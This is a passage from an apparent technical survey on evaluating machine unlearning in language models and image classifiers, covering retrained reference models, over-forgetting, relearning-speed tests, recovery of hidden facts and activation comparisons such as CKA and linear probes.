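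A filter based on activations can pass a test made of fresh questions from the same source, because it also blocks new questions that resemble those in the forget set. A filter that compares wording with the forget set would let almost any new question through. The model behind the activation filter is still as good at mathematics as it was before. Li, Sun and Weng count it as an advantage that questions outside the box get the original model's full ability, but those questions may include mathematics posed in an unfamiliar form. The weekday problem could fall inside or outside the box, and a test on GSM8K can't show which.

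Their other method shifts the activations of individual neurons while the model runs, away from values typical of the unwanted skill and towards those typical of a skill to keep. It removed less of the unwanted skill, and it was less precise when that skill was reading comprehension in one language. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a significant drop in comprehension of at least one other language. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical run would probably be somewhat worse.

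Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, tried to remove Llama-3-8B-Instruct's programming ability while keeping its mathematical ability. They gave the model problems from MBPP and used 1,009 different solutions it wrote as the forget set. Their method trains a small add-on module on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the model. It then adds a module trained on the retain set, GSM8K's training questions, and subtracts another trained on the forget set.

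The next table gives the percentage of problems solved. MBPP+ checks programs with 35 times as many test cases as MBPP.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| Preference training against the forget set | 69.8 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
| RMU | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| One subtraction, using external solutions | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.2 |
| *Reveal and Release* | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

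RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on forget-set text, cut the MBPP score by 70% without lowering the GSM8K score. Xie and colleagues' own method reduced the programming score to almost zero, but it also lowered the GSM8K score by 9.3 points, about five standard errors, leaving it far below RMU's. Even that score may overstate the model's remaining mathematical skill, because the retain set also came from GSM8K. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method preserved mathematics.

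The researchers better preserved neighbouring skills when they removed the ability to pick out people's names in a text. The score for names fell from 53.7 to 14.3 out of 100, while the score for organisations rose from 45.0 to 52.4. The rise probably came from the extra training on retained examples.

### What would the right score have been?

Both programming studies tested the skill with questions from the same source as the forget set. MBPP+ has stricter checks that make it harder for a faulty program to pass, but its questions are just as close to the forget set. A separate benchmark such as HumanEval would have been more informative. Counting refusals and broken output separately would also have helped.

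The lack of a retrained reference is a bigger problem, and it is unclear what that reference should be. Xie and colleagues' forget set consists of solutions the model wrote after training, so they can't have taught it to program. A model retrained without them would be the same as the original, so the correct MBPP score would be the original's 69.3%. By that standard, RMU's 20.6% is severe over-forgetting.

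If the aim is to remove programming as a whole, the right reference is a model that never saw any code. Such a model would probably solve almost no MBPP problems, so RMU's 20.6% would be too high. Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that code may help a model reason about mathematics, so a model trained without any might also score below 74.4% on GSM8K. The 9.3-point loss could therefore be either damage or an expected effect of removing all programming.

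These studies show that researchers can make a model fail most questions of a familiar type while leaving MMLU or GSM8K scores intact, but they can't establish whether that model resembles one that never learned the skill.

### Losing mathematics while unlearning biology

Unlearning can also destroy a skill unintentionally. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), Wang, Fan and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They measured the removal with WMDP and tested mathematics with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, a much harder competition.

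Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU. It prompts the model to reason about pieces of the forget-set text, then disturbs the activations on both the text and that reasoning. To protect reasoning in general, it also trains the model to keep its original activations on mathematics solutions. The table includes a version without this protection. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | WMDP | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
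|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion parameters** | | | |
| Original | 61.8 | 86.0 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 86.4 | 26.0 |
| R²MU without protection | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R²MU | 30.9 | 84.2 | 33.3 |
| **14 billion parameters** | | | |
| Original | 75.7 | 93.8 | 53.3 |
| RMU | 30.6 | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| R²MU without protection | 31.0 | 26.2 | 6.7 |
| R²MU | 30.7 | 91.0 | 50.0 |

RMU preserved the smaller model's performance on MATH-500 but lowered the larger model's score by 21 points. The smaller model's drop on AIME is weak evidence of damage because it amounts to only about two of the test's 30 problems. After negative preference optimization, which treats the forget-set text as an example of what not to write, the larger model solved no problems on either mathematics test.

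There is no retrained reference here either, but its absence matters less for mathematics than for the hazardous knowledge. Texts about viruses are unlikely to have taught a model much algebra, so the 21-point drop is very probably damage from unlearning. The filtered models in the previous section showed no comparable loss on general tests.

A developer who checks for damage only with MMLU can miss the loss of a skill. After unlearning with the unprotected version of R²MU, the smaller model could not solve a single mathematics problem, yet it scored 45.6% on MMLU, almost the same as the 46.0% it scored after RMU.

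Wang, Fan and colleagues' protection method worked well in mathematics, and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, also stayed within two points of the original models' scores. But the method would be a poor choice for the developer with the copied traces, because it keeps the model's activations on mathematics close to those of the original model, which still has whatever the traces taught it. Even if the developer used mathematics solutions from R for this, the method could still preserve the influence of F.

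### Has anyone unlearned reasoning traces?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on reasoning traces, unlearns them, and compares its performance on new mathematics with that of a model retrained without them. The arithmetic experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, discussed in the next section, start from a skill to be removed rather than a set of traces.

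Several papers combine unlearning with reasoning traces, but most are about what a model reveals in its traces. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that RMU brought final-answer accuracy on WMDP close to chance, but a judge model still found relevant information in 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger one's. According to *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), one measure of such leaks can mislead, because a positive result may mean either that the weights still contain the deleted material or only that the model replies differently when its answer begins differently. On a second model, changing the output format reversed the sign of the result.

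The nearest experiment to the copied-traces case is *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). It fine-tunes a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions that a program has corrupted according to fixed rules, then studies whether reinforcement learning can undo the effect. The base model solves 22% of GSM8K problems, so its score can rise or fall. Some versions of the experiment instead use traces laid out like worked solutions but containing only a single sum, such as 26 + 760, with a right or wrong answer. An unlearning experiment could use similar traces to distinguish between what a model learns from a solution's layout and what it learns from the reasoning.

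The corrupted traces are a known forget set that affects reasoning, so they provide much of what the missing experiment requires. But they contain faulty reasoning, whereas the copied traces improved the developer's model. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, so it can teach new mathematics while it repairs the damage. If the model ended up better than one retrained without the corrupted traces, the repair would be useful, but the model would not match that retrained reference.

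*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* supplies the other part, students that clearly learned from good traces, but it did not try to make them forget. Combining the two designs should not take much compute. Someone could fine-tune a model with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a mixture of traces and other mathematics, fine-tune a second copy of the same base model without the traces, and apply several unlearning methods to the first. Many university groups could repeat the whole procedure with ten seeds at that size.

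Judging from the related experiments, mild methods would probably leave much of the skill in place, just as further training on R left the targeted attacks largely intact. Strong methods might push mathematics performance well below the reference, as the unprotected R²MU did. This guess is weak because a poisoned image has little in common with a worked solution, and nobody knows how much of a skill learned from traces depends only on those traces after the model has practised it on other problems.

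## Does a matching score show that the skill is gone?

With enough questions and training runs, the developer could show that Model B's close match with the retrained reference on the chosen tasks is not luck. The two models might still behave differently on other prompts, and nobody can try every prompt. Even if they behaved identically on every prompt, their weights and internal activations could differ.

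To see how, imagine a model that turns each question into two internal numbers, a and b, and outputs 3a. Changing b has no effect that a user could notice. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves a general version of this for classifiers with a linear final layer. Write h for the activations that enter the final layer and W for that layer's weights, so that the output is Wh. If some nonzero vector z satisfies Wz = 0, then

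W(h + z) = Wh.

An unlearned model could therefore add z to its activations on every forget-set example and still give exactly the same outputs as the reference. Such a z always exists when a layer has more activations than outputs, as in an image classifier with 512 activations and ten classes. Language models usually have far more possible tokens than final activations, so a hidden difference would more likely be in their earlier layers.

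If unlearning is exact, the unlearned and retrained models will have the same distribution of results on every test, including tests that train the models further before scoring them. An evaluator can therefore look for hidden differences by training both models a little more and comparing how they change.

### Copying a model that lacks the skill

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes the cleanest experiment of this kind. For the language test, the researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on only the English. For the arithmetic test, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. These were simple equations and short word problems, such as sharing 24 cookies among students. The reference model's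 training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

They then trained each original model to copy its reference's outputs. At each position in a text, training reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_ref(t) log(p_ref(t) / p_copy(t)),

where p_ref(t) and p_copy(t) are the probabilities that the reference and the copy give to token t as the next one. The texts included Korean in one test and multiplication and division in the other, so the original learned to do as badly on them as a model that had never studied them. The divergence fell almost to zero. An ordinary unlearning method could hardly match the reference this well, because a developer who needs unlearning usually has no reference to copy.

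For comparison, the researchers trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same reference on the same texts. Its divergence also fell almost to zero.

The researchers then trained the reference and both copies for 500 steps on forget-set data, either about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. They repeated the training at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001. They tested the models every five steps on text or problems kept out of training, and compared the best result each model reached at any learning rate.

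At every learning rate, the copy made from the original model relearned the missing skill much faster than the reference did. The copy made from a random network relearned it at close to the reference's speed. An evaluator who compared only outputs from before the 500 steps would have passed both copies.

### Why a fresh network gave a different result

Both copies were trained to imitate the same reference on the same texts, but one started from the original model's weights, including those it used to multiply, and the other started from random weights. This training changes a model's weights only while its outputs differ from the reference's. For the original model, blocking the correct products may be enough to remove that difference. If so, further training would leave the rest of its mechanism for multiplying in place. The random network started without such a mechanism and was unlikely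 to learn one from the reference's poor answers to multiplication problems.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it comes from relearning speed, not from an analysis of the weights. The original model had also received more training in total than the other two, so it might have learned anything new faster. Teaching all three models a language that none of them had seen would help rule this out.

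The researchers repeated the copying with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. One method, maximum entropy, trains a model towards equal probabilities for every token on forget-set text. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. A random network that copied this unlearned model relearned much more slowly than the model itself. In some experiments, such copies relearned at close to the reference's speed. Copying helped less for arithmetic after RMU, which had left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on the operations it was supposed to keep.

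Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the paper also tries damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets how much noise to add. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep, or until it has gone through the training data once. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as the reference did, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train the reference. The method also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

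Needing fewer labels helps someone who wants to remove Korean from a model and doesn't know which documents contain it. The developer with the copied traces already has a list of those traces. By using the remaining 20% to 40% of the compute, it could train the actual reference, which it needs for the other tests anyway.

The method also did less well on a larger model. Google had trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers had enough compute for only 300 million in the repair. With α at 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, and with α at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. They expect a company with more compute and the original training data to do better.

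### Relearning speed beside the reference's

A model that has never seen the copied traces can still learn to find cycles from enough worked examples. If an unlearned model recovers the skill after further training, the new examples may have taught it that skill. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model they test. The evaluator must therefore give the reference model the same training and compare the two models.

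The table below gives invented scores on the new problems for Model B and five retrained references, after training on different numbers of solved cycle problems.

| Solved problems used in training | 0 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five references | 39 | 41 | 48 | 60 |
| Highest of the five references | 43 | 46 | 54 | 64 |
| Model B | 42 | 57 | 61 | 63 |

After training on 500 problems, Model B and the references all score about 62%, which was the original model's score. The result after 20 problems is much more informative, because Model B then scores 11 points higher than the best reference. Its residual share of 0.05 before this training did not reveal that difference.

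Real references can also vary a lot. *Erased, but Not Gone* trained image classifiers again on five images from the class they were supposed to have forgotten, and counted the passes over those images each model needed to recognise at least 90% of new images from the class. Before this training, all four unlearned models in the table had at most 0.02% accuracy on the forget set.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
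|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained references | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

SSD and POUR-D recovered well before any reference and did less damage to the other classes, which is good evidence that they had kept something useful. SCRUB recovered fastest but then misclassified every image from the other classes, possibly because it put nearly every image in the forgotten class. Evaluators should therefore track both the skill and the control tasks during relearning.

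In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) retrain only the final layer of an unlearned classifier, without using real images. They generate random activations and feed them to that layer. Activations that the layer confidently assigns to a retained class keep that label, while those with the least confident predictions get the forgotten class's label. The researchers then retrain the layer on both groups and test it on real images.

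Several unlearned models regained the forgotten class this way. But a model retrained without that class may also have general visual features good enough to support it, so Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained model's recovery score from the unlearned model's. The difference was positive for only some of the unlearning methods. The others had not shown more recoverable structure than a model that had never trained on the class.

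For the copied traces, a relearning test should use worked problems from templates that appear in neither F nor the final test. Every model should get the same problems in the same order. The evaluator should try several learning rates, because some unlearning methods slow further training at a particular rate without removing anything. As a control, the evaluator can also teach all the models an unrelated new skill. If Model B learns that faster than the references too, its speed with cycles is weak evidence about the traces.

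### Recovering facts without teaching them again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, criticise relearning time for lacking a reliable baseline. They instead split the facts to be unlearned at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V. The unlearning method targets both parts, and an attacker then retrains the model on T alone and tests it on V. If the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach the model anything about V, so any facts from V that it recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

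Their definition of removal is strict. Write θ for the original model's weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the answer to one question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The unlearned weights must give no clue about which year was correct.

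They mainly tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. Three of their datasets covered information from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. In each test, they trained the model on 628 facts and scored it on 157 others. They limited unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%.

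Training on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery would be a score of 52.8%. A model with no information left would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as a 42% recovery. Measured from 25% instead of zero, the recovery would be about 79%, which still suggests that most of the information was hidden rather than removed.

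By contrast, unlearning seemed to remove facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birthdays, then tried to unlearn them. At first, training on some birthdays brought back others, but a reviewer noticed that the dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger fixed this and repeated the experiments, this attack no longer recovered the birthdays. It still worked when they stored birthdays in some layers and applied unlearning only to others, so it could detect hidden birthdays in at least that case.

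Benchmarks such as TOFU also fine-tune models on invented facts, so they may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. The result is mildly encouraging for a developer that fine-tuned its model on copied traces, but it comes from a single dataset. Random birthdays may also be easy to remove because nothing else in the model depends on them. But the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated from one another, and those did come back after unlearning.

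The method is harder to use with skills. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP because training on some of them could teach a model to answer the rest. Training on half of the cycle problems would likewise teach a model to solve the other half.

An evaluator could instead train the unlearned model on one skill that F taught and test it on another. If the traces in F taught both finding cycles and an unusual way of factoring polynomials, training on factoring alone should not teach the model to find cycles. A sudden return of the cycle skill would suggest that unlearning had suppressed both skills and that practising one had brought back the other. The evaluator would still have to give a retrained reference the same factoring practice, since factoring might itself help with finding cycles.

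### Comparing activations

Other researchers compare models' activations directly, often with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The evaluator shows two models the same images and records the activations in one layer of each. For each model, the evaluator calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then compares the two sets of similarities. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same pattern, even if individual neurons have different roles in the two models.

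To run a linear probe, the evaluator freezes the network and trains a new final layer using the true labels, including those of the forgotten class. High accuracy on that class means that its images are still easy to separate from those of other classes.

The next table gives both measures for the forgotten class in *Erased, but Not Gone*. CKA is the average similarity to ten retrained classifiers.

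| Model | CKA | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained reference | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% |

None of the unlearned models matches the reference models on both measures, and a different model is closest on each. SCRUB is almost perfect when measured with a linear probe, but by CKA it is further from the reference models than the original model is. The forgotten class remained fairly easy to separate in the Amnesiac model, yet this was the only model that never relearned the class from five images. Failing to relearn in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

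The references also differed from one another. Their average CKA on the forgotten class was about 0.80, so we shouldn't expect an unlearned model to reach 1.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested unlearning on a larger problem, removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million images. Every unlearned model's activations were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Some extra resemblance to the original is almost inevitable, because unlearning starts from the original's weights and usually changes them only a little, while retraining starts from new random weights. The result is therefore weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it may seem.

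A second experiment by Kim and colleagues gives better evidence. It compared unlearning all the layers with unlearning only the last one. The two versions had similar activations and output scores, which suggests that most of the apparent forgetting happened in the final layer.

They also point out that removing random classes is a weak test, because a network may learn much the same features from the remaining classes. They therefore recommend removing classes that resemble those in a later task, such as bird classes before a test on bird species. An evaluator has the same problem when R contains many other solutions that use cycles.

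In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where language models stored information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own 5% of the weights that the researchers had set aside for these details. Existing unlearning methods did well on output tests but targeted the right weights poorly, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method restricted to the correct weights was much more resistant to these attacks.

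This shows that a model's outputs can score well even when the changes to its weights were poorly targeted. But Boglioni and colleagues did not compare their models with retrained ones. Also, unlike a phone number, a way of reasoning may not fit into a separate 5% of the weights.

### Do hidden differences matter?

If a company keeps its model's weights private and never trains the model again, users see only its outputs. An internal difference that never affects an output would not matter to them. But the company has checked only a sample of prompts, so a difference in activations can justify testing more prompts, especially if it appears when the model processes problems that need a cycle.

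The case changes if the company releases the weights or continues training, because a small amount of fine-tuning might bring back a hidden skill, perhaps without anyone intending it. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which fine-tuning on the retained data alone reversed the unlearning of particular examples. If ordinary mathematics training had the same effect on Model B, the developer could regain the benefit of the copied traces without using them again. The rival whose traces it copied could fairly object, even if Model B had matched the reference when it was tested.

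But not every internal difference is a hidden skill. The vector z in the proof could be meaningless noise, and unlearning may rearrange a network in ways that retraining would not. *Erased, but Not Gone* presents its measures as a way to diagnose problems, not as a requirement for every use of unlearning. Most of this evidence comes from image classes, where blocking one label in the final layer is enough to make a model appear to forget. Finding cycles has no single label to block, so the same shortcut may not work as well there.

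An unusual activation pattern is much stronger evidence that a skill survived when the model also relearns that skill faster than several retrained references. If Model B had unusual activations but learned cycles about as fast as the references, the evaluator would have little reason to say that it had kept what the traces taught.
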